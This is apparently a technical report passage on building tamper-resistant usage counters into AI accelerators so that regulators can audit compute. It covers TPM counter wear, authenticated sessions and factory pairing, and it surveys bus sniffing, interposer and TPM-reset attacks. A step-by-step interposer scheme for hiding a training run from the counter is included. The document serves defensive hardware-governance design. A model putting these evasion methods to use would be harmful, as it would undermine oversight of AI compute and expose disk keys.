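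An accelerator could follow the same rule with very little wear. Ten starts a day for five years would use about 18,000 writes. But after each power failure, somebody other than the owner would have to decide whether it was an accident. Gregor and colleagues justify the rule by assuming well-maintained servers with backup power and other servers ready to take over. A regulator responsible for hundreds of thousands of accelerators could have to make such decisions regularly, so charging by the interval seems more practical.

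*CRISP* takes another approach, letting a program continue while counter updates are pending but providing a check that blocks until the counter has caught up. If the program calls this check before it sends anything important outside, an attacker can erase only work that nobody outside has seen. An accelerator might likewise hold back a finished model or an answer until the counter catches up. This suits a device that releases results occasionally. But in large training runs, accelerators exchange data with each other continuously, and waiting minutes for the next increment would stop the run.

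### Wearing the counter out on purpose

An owner can also attack the memory by wearing it out, using up 300,000 writes in about eight hours at 10 increments a second, or in about two hours at 25 ms per increment. Requiring the accelerator's signature for every increment stops the owner from sending these commands directly. On a motherboard TPM, however, the owner may be able to write repeatedly to other indexes. If the TPM spreads all its writes over the same cells, those writes would wear out the counter too.

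The owner could instead wear out the counter by restarting the accelerator repeatedly, because charging in advance uses one write at every start. An automatic switch that turned the power off and on every ten seconds would use 300,000 writes in 35 days.

*CRISP* limits how often its counter may rise, partly to extend the hardware's life, and its optimised configuration allows at most one increment every 100 ms. At that rate, the eMMC counter it simulates would take nearly 14 years to reach its maximum of about 4.3 billion, but this maximum is the largest number the counter can hold, not a measurement of wear. A TPM incremented at the same rate would last between 8 and 39 hours.

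For a TPM, the limit has to be several minutes and has to work across restarts. An accelerator without a clock that runs when the power is off cannot measure how long ago it last wrote. It could wait nine minutes after each start before its first increment, which would make 300,000 writes last five years however often the owner switched the power off and on. Every start would then include nine idle minutes, even when the owner is honest. A designer could shorten the wait after a clean shutdown if the accelerator can record that shutdown in a way that the owner cannot replay.

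### Failing open and failing closed

What the accelerator does after a counter wears out determines whether the owner gains anything. A system fails open if it continues without the counter's protection, and fails closed if it stops. Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security firmware for Arm microcontrollers, shows how a design can fail open by accident. It can encrypt data in external memory and use counters in the microcontroller's own flash to detect rollback.

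jeremyherbert, a developer on Nordic Semiconductor's support forum, worked out that this protection was good for only 10,000 writes on Nordic's nRF53 and nRF91 chips, however durable the external memory. One write an hour would reach that limit in 14 months. Beyond it, the developer concluded, one must assume that the counters could fall to zero and the rollback protection fail insecurely. This was a worst-case reading of the design, not a failure that anyone had observed.

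In 2022 the firmware's counter code accepted a success code from the flash driver and did not read the value back. The driver's interface was meant to report the status of the operation, not to verify the stored data. Worn flash might therefore keep an old value while the firmware continued as if the increment had worked. A brief voltage disturbance during the write could have the same effect on unworn memory.

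If an accelerator's counter sticks at 300,000 and the firmware copies that reading into each new log entry, every later log will carry the same count, and the owner can restore any of them. The accelerator should instead calculate the expected value, 300,001, and compare it with an authenticated reading after the increment. It should stop if the two differ, the TPM returns an error, or no reply arrives within a set time. *CRISP* uses such a timeout to stop an attacker from delaying increments to extend the period in which work is unprotected.

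Failing closed removes the owner's reason to wear out the counter, because doing so would disable the accelerator. If the accelerator failed open, the owner could wear out the counter with eight hours of rapid writes and then use the accelerator unrecorded for years. But if it fails closed, a cloud customer or an intruder who could trigger increments might disable an expensive accelerator by wearing out a cheap chip, so the limits on increments have to apply to them as well.

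Wear from normal use is easier to plan for, because each increment of an ordinary NV counter is one write. The accelerator can compare the count with its value at installation and warn the owner well before 300,000 writes. The manufacturer could then replace the counter chip during planned maintenance, but would have to carry the old count over to the new chip.

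## Binding an accelerator to one chip with an authenticated session

An accelerator can detect any forged, altered or replayed message from its counter chip if the two chips share a secret before they reach the owner. The TPM 2.0 standard defines a suitable session, and several groups have used such sessions to protect the wires between a CPU and its TPM. Their designs were for disk keys and boot measurements, so a usage counter needs a few changes. No session can stop an interposer (a device on the wires between two chips) from blocking messages, so the accelerator has to stop or slow down when it receives no reply from its counter.

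### Pairing at the factory

The accelerator first needs a secret. The factory can burn a random 256-bit number into the accelerator's fuses, where only the trusted circuit that starts the processor can read it. Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) calls such a number the Host Secret and recommends deriving separate values from it for separate purposes. The accelerator can derive the counter's password, K, from this secret each time it starts, so it needs no rewritable memory to store K.

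The TPM has an identity of its own, called an endorsement key. The private half never leaves the chip, and the TPM's maker signs a certificate for the public half. The two chips could pair in five steps, of which the first three adapt the 2023 guidance:

1. The accelerator reads the TPM's public endorsement key and checks its certificate back to the TPM's maker.
2. It uses that key to open an encrypted session that only the TPM can read.
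3. Inside the session, it uses platform authorisation to create a counter with K as its password.
4. It raises the counter once and reads the result.
5. The factory records which two chips belong together and burns a fuse that marks the accelerator as paired.

The fourth step finalizes the counter's Name, the hash that identifies it. The hash covers an attribute showing whether anyone has written to the index, so the Name changes at the first increment and then stays fixed. The accelerator's firmware can calculate the final Name in advance and use it in every later command.

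The paired fuse stops the owner from obtaining a fresh counter. Trusted Computing Group guidance allows trusted firmware to create a missing index after the machine has left the factory. This is safe for a disk key, because a blank TPM has no key to release, but it would let an accelerator's owner start a new count. If the fuse is burnt and the counter is missing, the firmware must stop.

A TPM can also fail or wear out, so the designer may reserve a few more fuses for later pairings. The accelerator would include the pairing number when it derives K, and would burn the next fuse only on an order signed by its manufacturer. It would then derive a different K, and the old TPM could no longer produce valid replies.

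### How the session authenticates both chips

The accelerator and the TPM start a session by exchanging nonces, which are random numbers for one use only. Each then computes the same session key. Part 1 of the TPM 2.0 library defines the key as follows, where ‖ means joining values end to end:

sessionKey = KDFa(H, bindAuth ‖ salt, "ATH", nonceTPM, nonceCaller, bits)

The accelerator then attaches an HMAC to each command, and the TPM attaches one to each successful reply:

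commandHMAC = HMAC(sessionKey ‖ auth, cpHash ‖ nonceCaller ‖ nonceTPM ‖ attributes)

responseHMAC = HMAC(sessionKey ‖ auth, rpHash ‖ nonceTPM ‖ nonceCaller ‖ attributes)

The two hashes summarise the command and the reply:

cpHash = H(commandCode ‖ Names ‖ parameters)

rpHash = H(responseCode ‖ commandCode ‖ parameters)

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The session's hash function, such as SHA-256 |
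| KDFa | A function that uses HMAC to derive a key of a chosen length, given by "bits"; "ATH" is a fixed label |
| bindAuth | The password of the TPM object to which the caller binds the session; empty in an unbound session |
| salt | A random value that the caller encrypts to a TPM key; empty in an unsalted session |
| auth | The password of the object that the command uses; both chips leave it out if the session is bound to that object |
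| nonceCaller | The accelerator's latest random value, new for each command |
| nonceTPM | The TPM's latest random value, new for each successful reply |
| attributes | A byte of flags, such as whether the session continues |
| commandCode, responseCode | The numbers that identify the command and its result |
| Names | The Names of the objects that the command uses, here the counter |
| parameters | The remaining contents of the command or reply |

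The full command formula has room for further nonces when a second session encrypts the parameters, which a counter does not need.

An interposer without the session key cannot compute the HMAC for a command or a reply. It cannot redirect an increment to another counter, because the command's HMAC covers the counter's Name. It also cannot replay an old reply, because that reply's HMAC covers an old nonceCaller.

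A salted session gets its secret from a random number that the accelerator encrypts to the TPM's public key. Only the TPM can decrypt the number, so a valid reply must come from the holder of the private key. But anyone can open a salted session, so opening one does not authenticate the caller to the TPM. The caller must also prove possession of a password or signing key.

A bound session derives its secret from a password that both chips already store. If the accelerator binds the session to its counter, whose password is K, a valid HMAC shows each chip that the other has K. In its 2023 guidance, the Trusted Computing Group uses a salted session for provisioning and a bound session at each boot, because binding needs only a hash calculation and salting needs a slower public-key operation. The same arrangement suits an accelerator, provided that K is long and random. If K were short, an eavesdropper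 who recorded the nonces and one HMAC could test guesses at it on another computer.

Salting helps only if the accelerator can verify whose public key it is using. If it requests a key from the TPM and accepts any key it receives, an interposer can substitute its own, decrypt the salt and compute the same session key. The interposer can then imitate a TPM whose counter reads 40, and every HMAC will be correct. A manufacturer's certificate shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. To verify that the responses come from its own TPM, the accelerator must compare the key with one recorded at pairing or use the shared password K.

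A session can also encrypt the first parameter of a command or reply, if that parameter has a suitable format. Encryption matters at the factory, when K crosses the wires, and on a PC whose TPM releases a disk key. It adds little once an accelerator is in use, because the owner may know the count and an increment command has no parameters to encrypt.

### From restart to recorded work

After the accelerator has checked its firmware and derived K, it can restore its log and begin work as follows. It orders the log write and the increment according to the rule for charging each interval in advance.

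1. The accelerator sends a fresh nonce and opens a session bound to the counter. The TPM replies with its own nonce.
2. The accelerator reads the counter with another fresh nonce and checks the reply's HMAC. The authenticated value is c.
3. It loads the log from flash, checks the signatures and the hash chain, and finds the number of the last entry, n. It accepts the log if n = c or n = c + 1.
4. If the log is one entry ahead, it raises the counter to match.
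5. Before each interval of work, it writes a signed log entry with the next number.
6. It sends the increment and checks the HMAC on the reply.
7. It reads the counter with a fresh nonce, confirms that the value matches the new entry, and starts work.

The first exchange has no HMAC, but an interposer gains nothing by changing its nonces. The two chips would then derive different session keys, and the next HMAC check would fail.

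The separate read in the last step is necessary because the reply to an increment does not contain the count. The reply's HMAC proves that the TPM reported success for that command. The read returns the counter's current value and also detects a write that the TPM reported as successful but did not store.

Accepting a log that is one entry ahead of the counter lets the owner substitute entries. Suppose the accelerator signs entry 41 for job A, and the owner cuts the power before the counter increments. The owner restores the 40-entry log and restarts the accelerator, which signs a different entry 41 for job B. The owner now has two genuine versions of entry 41. After job B has run and the counter stands at 41, the owner can restart the accelerator with the version that names job A.

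The accelerator can prevent this by raising the counter at every start before it signs an entry for work. If the log was one entry ahead of the counter, the increment that brings the counter level with the log is enough. Otherwise, the accelerator first writes a blank restart entry and raises the counter to match it. The first entry for work then has a number that the accelerator could not have signed before the restart. At ten starts a day for five years, the extra increments would use about 6% of the lowest published endurance figure.

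The accelerator's nonces need a real source of randomness. An accelerator without rewritable memory might generate them from a seed in its fuses, but it would then produce the same sequence after every restart. An interposer that had recorded an earlier session could replay the TPM's side of it, including the TPM's opening nonce. The session key and the HMACs would match, and the accelerator would accept the old count. A hardware random-number generator avoids this, but it has to keep working when the owner changes the chip's voltage or temperature.

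### Lost messages and lost power

The table shows what happens when an accelerator with 40 recorded intervals tries to start the next one.

| Event | Count in the TPM | What the accelerator observes | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interposer drops the increment command | 40 | No reply | Open a new session, read 40 and send the increment again |
| An interposer drops the TPM's reply | 41 | No reply | Open a new session, read 41 and continue without another increment |
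| The power fails after the log write but before the increment | 40 | After the restart, a log at 41 and a counter at 40 | Raise the counter to 41 |
| The power fails after the increment but before the log write, in a design that increments first | 41 | After the restart, a log at 40 and a counter at 41 | Stop, because an old log would look the same |
| An interposer replays an old reply | 40 or 41 | An HMAC that does not match the fresh nonce | Discard the reply, then open a new session and read the counter |

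The accelerator can't at first tell a dropped command from a dropped reply, so it has to read the counter before deciding whether to resend the increment. If only the reply was dropped, resending would leave the counter at 42 and the log at 41, and the next restart would look like a rollback.

The accelerator also has to open a new session before that read. The TPM chooses a new nonce for each successful reply, so an accelerator that missed a reply doesn't know the latest nonce, and its next HMAC in the old session would fail. A TPM normally treats a failed HMAC as a wrong password, so the factory should exempt the counter from lockout.

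A TPM sends error codes without an HMAC, so the accelerator should trust them less than successful replies. An interposer can forge one, such as the warning that writes are arriving too quickly. The accelerator may wait and try again, but an error proves nothing about the count. When deciding whether to work, the accelerator should treat an error as if it had received no reply.

An interposer could also hold an increment command and deliver it later. The command would remain valid while its session stayed open in the TPM. The count would then rise by one more than the accelerator expected, making an honest log look old. The owner would gain only if the accelerator accepted a log that was one entry behind, so the accelerator should reject such logs.

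The owner can restart the TPM while the accelerator keeps running. *TPM Security*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that an attacker on the bus can control the TPM's hardware reset. A reset ends the session, so the accelerator must open a new one and read the counter. An ordinary NV counter keeps its value, but an orderly counter may jump ahead, as after a power cut.

### Linux sessions and the unverified key

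The designs for CPUs differ most in when the processor learns which TPM to trust. The Linux kernel runs on PCs from many makers and knows no TPM key when it starts, so it cannot rely on earlier pairing. Since version 6.10, it has opened sessions using a key that the TPM derives from its null seed, a secret that changes at each reset. According to the comments in the kernel's *tpm2 sessions* code, no session can protect the first request for this key. An interposer could return its own public key and read or change everything that follows.

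The kernel therefore publishes the null-seed key's Name so that other software can check it later. That software has the TPM certify the key and traces the TPM's identity back to its manufacturer. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a successful check means all the kernel's TPM messages since startup were secure. Until someone runs this check, the session can't be trusted, because it authenticates whichever device supplied the key.

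Chris Fenner, a Google engineer, made this objection in *Decorative Cryptography* (2026). In a February 2026 message to kernel developers, Fenner added that the HMACs and encryption add almost no delay. The main delay comes from a new public-key exchange for every command. An accelerator with a bound session avoids that exchange, so its delays should be much shorter than those in the 2024 kernel test.

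The kernel originally enabled the sessions by default on 64-bit x86 machines. In August 2025, Sakkinen, in *[PATCH] tpm*, proposed disabling them by default, and a reviewer agreed that they added overhead without enough benefit. Fenner's 2026 post shows that this became the default. Sakkinen had also suggested replacing the null-seed key with a permanent one, which would let a machine recognise the same TPM each time.

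The programme of the Southern California Linux Expo (2026) describes the null key as a novel defence against a wide range of TPM attacks. The key is useful for detecting resets, because the old key stops working when the seed changes. An accelerator could use it for that purpose, but not to identify its counter chip. Checking the key later would also be too late if the accelerator had already accepted an old log and started work.

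### Secrets set at manufacture

The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 guidance comes closest to what an accelerator needs. The CPU and the TPM share a Host Secret set at provisioning. At boot, the firmware hashes this secret into an extend index that the TPM clears at each restart, and the TPM releases the disk key only if the resulting hash is correct. A TPM moved to another machine will not release the key, because that machine lacks the Host Secret.

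A usage counter needs different settings from those in the guidance, starting with an index that keeps its value across restarts. The guidance also lets anyone read or extend the index and uses the password only to form the bound session, whereas the accelerator's counter should require K for every increment. The firmware can make both changes when it sets up the index, so an ordinary TPM could support them without new hardware.

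HP sells a version of factory pairing for PCs called TPM Guard, which it announced in March as an encrypted link between the TPM and the CPU (HP, 2026). HP told SecurityWeek, in *Dell and HP Roll Out Quantum-Resistant Device Security*, that it binds the TPM to one CPU by setting a shared hardware key during manufacture. According to HP's FAQ, the company wrote firmware for both chips, and the TPM stops working if removed.

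HP planned to release TPM Guard from July 2026 on selected business PCs, at first as a firmware update. PCs already in use must therefore either have received a suitable key at the factory or get one some other way. In footnotes, HP limits the claimed protection to certain physical attacks. Its public description does not give the protocol, so a board designer cannot yet check how the protocol handles a lost reply or a replaced TPM.

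The principle would transfer well to an accelerator, since the same manufacturer can place both chips on one board and set the key, but the product would not because it depends on firmware for particular CPUs. HP worked with AMD and Intel on the product, according to ITPro's *It's not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole*, and has proposed the technology to the Trusted Computing Group. HP expects a new TPM standard to take a couple of years to roll out. An accelerator maker that wanted to act sooner would have to write equivalent firmware or build the bound session from existing TPM commands.

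In *TALUS*, Chakraborty, Schwarz and Bugiel built a prototype that comes nearer to a usage counter. It connects Intel SGX, which runs protected programs called enclaves inside a CPU, to an Infineon SLB 9670 TPM. The CPU and the TPM share keys in advance and encrypt their messages. The TPM uses a signal called locality to distinguish commands sent by the processor's microcode from those sent by the operating system.

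In one test, an enclave incremented a TPM counter at each start and continued only if the count was below a limit. The limit could stay in ordinary storage, because an attacker who restored an older one would only reduce the number of starts left. An accelerator's usage allowance could work the same way, with a regulator periodically signing a new limit. An owner who restored an old limit would lose allowance.

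The researchers measured 17.45 ms for the increment, read and comparison together. A read alone took about 7.5 ms, which leaves roughly 10 ms for the increment and the comparison. This is much faster than the 25 ms per write that *CRISP* lists.

However, Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure the speed of the fully protected design. Only Intel could add the design to its processors' microcode, so they tested its security on an emulator and its speed on a real SGX processor, over a channel that a malicious operating system could have altered. The prototype also relies on an honest chipset to prevent a cuckoo attack, in which an attacker connects the program to a different TPM. An accelerator could use the same kind of counter check, but it should not rely on the chipset or on locality, because its owner can reach the wires that carry the chipset's messages and the locality signal.

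### Keys that depend on the firmware

Pairing alone does not protect a fixed secret K, because an owner might load an old firmware version with a known flaw and use it to extract K. Installing patched firmware later would not help, because an interposer that knew K could still imitate the TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) makes the same point about CPUs, that a static secret known to early boot software is not enough if the attacker can change that software.

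The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) makes the key depend on the firmware. A trusted circuit inside the processor combines a built-in secret with a hash of the firmware about to run and derives the key from the result. The circuit also signs a certificate that identifies the firmware the key belongs to.

In 2022, Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel demonstrated Project Kirkland, an early design for protecting a TPM's bus. According to Microsoft's Russinovich, firmware updates to the TPM and the CPU's root of trust (its built-in trusted circuit) were enough to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and substitution. The CPU proves to the TPM that it is the authorised caller, and cryptography protects secrets sent over the bus.

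A Google engineer explained a similar method at the Open Source Firmware Conference the same year. In *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers* (2022), a DICE service in the CPU sets up the protected channel, and a remote party can check the result. Trust therefore begins at boot and depends on a certificate for the running firmware.

This approach could also work for an accelerator that has a DICE identity. Caliptra, which Microsoft announced alongside Kirkland, provides one, so an accelerator with Caliptra would have the main component needed on its side of the connection. Its maker would still have to write the firmware that communicates with the TPM.

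The Trusted Computing Group's May 2026 draft gives a full procedure for data centres. Its preferred version uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol with which two devices can authenticate each other and open an encrypted channel. Applied to an accelerator, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The accelerator's root of trust measures the firmware and derives a DICE key.
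2. The firmware reads the TPM's public SPDM key and adds it to the measurements, which changes the accelerator's own key and certificate.
3. The accelerator uses the changed key to open an SPDM session with the TPM.
4. The TPM lets a caller use the counter only if the caller opened the session with the key named in the counter's policy.

The second step ties the accelerator's key to the TPM it found at boot. If an owner attaches a different TPM, the accelerator derives a different key and cannot use objects that belong to the original pair. The certificate also shows a remote verifier which TPM the accelerator was using.

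The draft also has a version for chips without SPDM. The Trusted Computing Group intends it as a stopgap. The accelerator would salt a TPM session with the endorsement key or another key that the verifier trusts, and add that key to its measurements. It would then sign with its DICE key to satisfy the counter's policy. Both versions authenticate the same two chips and the firmware, but the stopgap could work with TPMs already on the market.

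Neither version requires a pairing step. Jeff Andersen, who co-chairs the group's data-centre work, explains in *New TCG Work Group formed to overcome malicious attacks against data centers* that current designs make it hard to bond a CPU permanently to a TPM. The draft leaves the remote verifier to decide whether a particular TPM and processor belong together.

That is adequate for checking a machine's present state, but it allows gaps in a lifetime usage record. An owner could attach another genuine TPM, run the accelerator for two weeks, and then restore the original TPM and its log. At the next audit, the verifier would see the original TPM and a matching log, with no trace of the two weeks. An accelerator that follows the draft must also hold a fixed record of its own TPM and refuse to work with any other.

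A second difficulty is that a firmware update would change the accelerator's key. The draft does not cover moving TPM objects to new boot firmware, so the accelerator would be locked out of its own counter. The TPM library's TPM2_PolicyAuthorize command lets a named signer approve new policies, and the manufacturer could use it to approve the key that each accelerator will derive after an update. The manufacturer would also need a way to withdraw old approvals, or the owner could return to flawed firmware and regain access to the counter.

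A lost message is easier to recover from when protecting a counter than when protecting boot measurements. In the draft's procedure, the processor responds to a missing message by ending the session and disabling its key until the next reset, because a missing measurement could hide altered software. With a counter, a missing increment can be detected at the next authenticated read, so the accelerator can try again without a reset. This matters when one restart would interrupt a training run across thousands of chips.

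The draft is open for comment, and the Trusted Computing Group advises readers not to design products from it yet. The draft's attack model excludes denial of service, opening a chip's package, and theft of the root secrets. The last two exclusions are serious if the accelerator's owner has a laboratory.

### When the counter does not answer

An accelerator that relies on an external usage counter has to fail closed, meaning it stops working when cut off from the counter, because its owner has a reason to block the counter. On an ordinary PC, blocking the TPM harms the owner, so designers can treat it as a nuisance.

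Even a short grace period is risky. If the accelerator is allowed to run unrecorded for ten minutes after it loses contact with the counter chip, the owner could let it start normally, block the wires when the next increment is due, use the ten minutes and then restart it. The accelerator would not remember earlier grace periods, so the owner could repeat this indefinitely.

The accelerator can safely run only for time that the counter has already recorded. If nine-minute intervals are recorded in advance and a fault occurs, it can finish the current interval and must then stop. A longer interval would let it survive longer faults. If each increment covers 90 minutes and the accelerator records the next one when 45 minutes remain, it always has at least 45 minutes to recover from a fault. This needs only about 29,000 increments over five years of continuous work. However, the record is coarser,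 and a power failure could waste up to two and a quarter hours of the owner's credit.

Instead of stopping completely, an accelerator could slow to 1% of its peak speed, which would still let it save its work, run diagnostics and report the fault. Ten thousand B200s would need about 14 years at that speed to perform 10^26 operations, compared with 51 days at full speed. The speed limit has to be in hardware or in firmware that the owner cannot alter, and it must apply from the moment the accelerator starts, before it receives any message from its counter.

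## Experiments on the TPM bus: sniffing, interposers and resets

Researchers have read secrets from the wires between a computer and its TPM, altered the messages on those wires, and reset the TPM while the computer kept running. Some of the equipment cost less than $100, and several attacks took minutes. An accelerator's owner could use the same methods against a counter that lacks an authenticated session. But none of these experiments lowered an NV counter or involved an accelerator. They targeted disk-encryption keys and boot measurements, mostly on PCs, so the consequences for a usage counter are inferred from how each attack works.

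### Reading the wires

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can rely on the TPM alone to protect its key. The TPM releases the key during startup if the computer is running the expected software, and the key then crosses the bus unencrypted. Anyone who records it there can decrypt the disk without breaking into the chip at either end of the bus.

Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes sniffing the keys from the LPC buses of an HP laptop board and a Microsoft Surface Pro 3. The Surface had a TPM 2.0 chip, which can encrypt the replies that carry the key, but Windows did not turn this feature on. Microsoft replied that it already knew of the behaviour, that it applied to all discrete TPMs, and that concerned customers should require a further check, such as a PIN, before startup.

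Nurmi (2020) read a BitLocker key from the SPI bus of a Dell laptop. The TPM had no legs for a probe to grip, but it shared the bus with a larger flash chip, so Nurmi clipped the probes onto the flash chip. Hiding the TPM's contacts therefore gives little protection if the same wires are exposed elsewhere on the board. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* describes a test in which the Dolos Group sniffed the key of a well-secured laptop and then used the decrypted system to enter a company's internal network.

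In 2026 the same weakness was reported in Moxa industrial computers, which protect a Linux disk key by keeping it in a TPM storage index. The key crossed the SPI bus unencrypted when the computer read that index. An accelerator would use the same read command for its counter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw high severity.

| Source | Target | Equipment | Time | Result |
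|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Security | HP laptop board, Surface Pro 3 | About NZ$40 for the Surface | Not stated | Both keys read, Surface disk decrypted |
| Nurmi | Dell Latitude E5470 | Commercial logic analyser | Under a minute to record, a few minutes in all | Key read, disk decrypted |
| *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* | Company laptop | Simple and fairly cheap, no soldering | Under 30 minutes for the whole attack | Key read, company network entered |
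| INCIBE | Moxa industrial computers | Probes on the SPI bus, cost not stated | Extended access | Stored data open to decryption |

*Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) lists three tools: a professional logic analyser for $1,499, a board with a programmable chip for $97 and a microcontroller for about $10. INCIBE stresses that an attacker needs possession of a Moxa computer, suitable equipment and time, so brief access is not enough. That may reassure a factory operator who keeps the computers in locked cabinets, but an accelerator's owner has all three.

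Moxa's first repair was a firmware change that encrypted the disk key on the bus. In June 2026, Moxa's *CVE-2026-9266* reported that the encryption gave no effective protection because the firmware had left something out when it set up the session. An attacker could still record the traffic and work out the disk key. The advisory does not name the omission, but a missing salt and binding could have this effect. If a session has neither, and the object it uses has no password, an eavesdropper can compute the session's encryption key from the nonces.

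A mistake like this is hard to notice because every command still succeeds. An accelerator maker should therefore record the bus traffic of finished boards and try to calculate the session key from it, which requires only the equipment an attacker would use.

The count need not be secret, so sniffing is dangerous mainly when it reveals the counter's password, K. TPM 2.0 lets a caller authorise a command by sending the password unencrypted, and an accelerator that incremented its counter this way would expose K the first time it did so. Using an HMAC session for reads would not help, because K is the secret that protects those reads. The owner could program an interposer to answer in the TPM's place with any count and a valid HMAC.

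A sniffer can also reveal when the accelerator increments its counter. Werling and colleagues point out that TPM encryption covers parameters but leaves command headers visible. The owner could use this to cut the power just before an increment, but would gain nothing if the accelerator counts each interval before it starts.

### Altering the messages

Jeremy Boone of the security company NCC Group built an interposer for the I2C bus and used it to forge boot measurements (Boone, 2018, *TPM Genie*). As a computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which adds it to a running record. TPM Genie replaced a hash on its way to the TPM, so a computer with altered firmware could obtain a signed statement that it was running the original.

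TPM Genie could also replace the random numbers that Linux requested from the TPM, and it crashed the Linux kernel by changing a length field in a reply. Boone's design used an Arduino, a hobbyist microcontroller board, and did not yet explicitly support TPM 2.0. Boone estimates that a practised attacker could install an interposer in seconds if the TPM plugs into a socket. According to a 2022 talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference, the equipment for such attacks on modern servers costs less than $30.

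Boone doubted that the Arduino could keep up with the faster LPC and SPI buses, but their speed is unlikely to protect a TPM for long. According to Nurmi, the TPM standard requires chips on SPI to support clock speeds of 10 to 24 MHz. In *Hello Again*, Werling and colleagues built an interposer around a small Raspberry Pi board for flash chips whose buses can reach 100 MHz, although their first version was unreliable on one laptop.

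Against a counter without authentication, the interposer's job is simple. Suppose the TPM's counter and the accelerator's log both stand at 40, and the owner wants to hide a two-week training run:

1. The owner copies the log and fits an interposer that stores a number of its own, starting at 40.
2. When the accelerator sends an increment, the interposer discards it, adds one to its own number and reports success.
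3. When the accelerator reads the counter, the interposer returns its own number, which matches the growing log.
4. After the run, the owner restores the old log and removes the interposer.

The accelerator then has a genuine TPM that reads 40 and a genuine log with 40 entries. An auditor could find the fraud only from marks on the board or from evidence kept elsewhere. Boone did not try this on a counter, but the attack requires only intercepting commands and changing fields in replies, and TPM Genie did both. The authenticated session from the previous section stops the attack at the third step, because the interposer cannot compute the HMAC for a false count.

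Boone recommends soldering the TPM to the board, covering it with a metal shield and epoxy, and burying the wires in an inner layer. An owner with an electronics bench and time could defeat all of these measures, but they would add work for each board, which matters if the owner has thousands. They would also make it harder to remove an interposer without leaving marks an inspector could find.

Some servers already contain a chip that could act as an interposer. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft warns that some systems have programmable logic chips between the processor and the TPM, and that an attacker with remote access to one might interfere with the bus. The group's 2023 guidance gives a similar example of an attacker taking over a controller that manages the bus. An owner who could reprogram such chips might attack a whole data centre with one piece of software. Connecting the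 accelerator directly to its counter chip avoids this risk.

### Flaws in the software that reads the replies

Boone's team also reviewed the software that computers use to communicate with TPMs, and found more than 30 flaws that could let a malformed reply corrupt memory. There were 6 in the Linux kernel, 10 in the Tianocore firmware, 13 in tboot (a program that starts an operating system in a measured state) and a few in other startup software. Many arose because the software used a length stated in the reply without checking it. For example, tboot's function for reading an NV index copied as many bytes as the reply specified, even if they did not fit.

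An HMAC does not prevent this kind of attack if the software processes a reply before checking it. In the Linux drivers, the faulty code ran before the higher layers verified anything. On an accelerator, a similar flaw could let the owner take over the firmware that holds K, and a strong session would then offer no protection. A correct reply to a counter read has a known length, so the firmware should reduce the risk by checking for that exact length, or the length of a bare error code, before it copies anything.

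Several programs gained little from authenticated sessions because they used them badly. Boone found that developers left sessions out where the standard made them optional. When tboot asked the TPM to release a secret, it attached an HMAC to the command but never checked the HMAC on the reply. An accelerator with that fault would accept any count an interposer sent. Linux obtained its nonces from the TPM's random-number generator over the same bus the nonces were meant to protect, so an interposer could choose them. For the same reason, an accelerator should not get its nonces from the counter chip.

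Boone could not find any host driver that used the manufacturer's certificate to check the TPM's key. According to Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets*, an underlying problem for PCs is that it is hard to establish trust with a TPM if the main processor cannot store a secret. Factory pairing avoids that problem for an accelerator.

### Resetting the TPM by itself

A TPM holds boot measurements in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. They return to their starting values when the TPM resets, which the design assumes will happen only when the whole computer restarts. In 2004, Bernhard Kauer discovered that some TPM 1.1 chips could be made to reset alone. Werling and colleagues showed that the same approach still works on recent computers with TPM 2.0. Their attack has four stages:

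1. The attacker starts the computer with Linux from a USB stick. The TPM records that Linux is running, so it will not release the Windows disk key.
2. The attacker resets only the TPM, which clears the measurements while Linux keeps running.
3. The attacker sends the TPM the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced. Most come from the computer's own log, and the attacker can reconstruct the rest from public certificates.
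4. The TPM finds the expected measurements and releases the key.

The researchers unlocked the disks of a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop and a workstation with an ASRock motherboard, both running Windows 11 with an Infineon TPM. Each attack took less than 10 minutes of physical access and needed no special hardware except cable costing at most $5. They argue that a reset is therefore easier than sniffing, contrary to the Trusted Computing Group's view that passive attacks usually take less effort. The attack fails if the disk also needs a PIN, and some boards may link the TPM's reset to that of the whole system. When birb007 (2024) tried a similar attack, the simplest form worked on a Dell desktop but restarted the processor on an AMD motherboard, where interrupting the TPM's power was still an option.

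Software alone can sometimes cause the reset. birb007 put computers into a sleep state that cut power to the TPM, and stopped the operating system from saving the measurements first. An older Intel machine woke with the measurements cleared. Newer machines appeared to detect the irregular shutdown and marked most of the important registers, which blocked the attack on default disk encryption. *TPM GPIO fail* (2024) describes another method for Intel systems, in which the operating system takes control of the pin that resets the TPM. Startup firmware can lock that pin, but the article reports finding no device that did so correctly.

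Intel declined to fix a variant of the pin attack that begins with malicious boot firmware, arguing that anybody with physical access could already use an interposer. For an accelerator, that argument is a reason to plan for resets, because the adversary is an owner with physical access.

### What a reset does to a counter

A reset ends the accelerator's session but does not lower an NV counter. The TPM specification, which birb007 quotes, requires persistent values to survive.

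The more serious risk is that a TPM is less restricted just after a reset than later. The Chromium Projects' *Privilege escalation via unchecked TPM reset* describes a case relevant to usage counters. On a few Chromebook models, a hardware design fault let the operating system reset the TPM without restarting the processor. Startup firmware normally locks parts of the TPM, but it did not run again after this reset, so an attacker with full control of the operating system could gain access meant only for firmware. Among other things, the laptops lost their protection against old versions of the firmware and kernel. Google blocked the software route with an update and changed the reset circuit in newly made devices.

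On a TPM 2.0 chip, platform authorisation has no password after a reset until the firmware sets one. An owner who reset the chip separately could use that gap to delete a counter that the platform had created. The policy-delete attribute prevents this if the owner cannot satisfy the deletion policy. Even without that attribute, the owner could not create a replacement counter with the password K, which the owner does not know, so the attack would fail against an accelerator that stops when its counter is missing.

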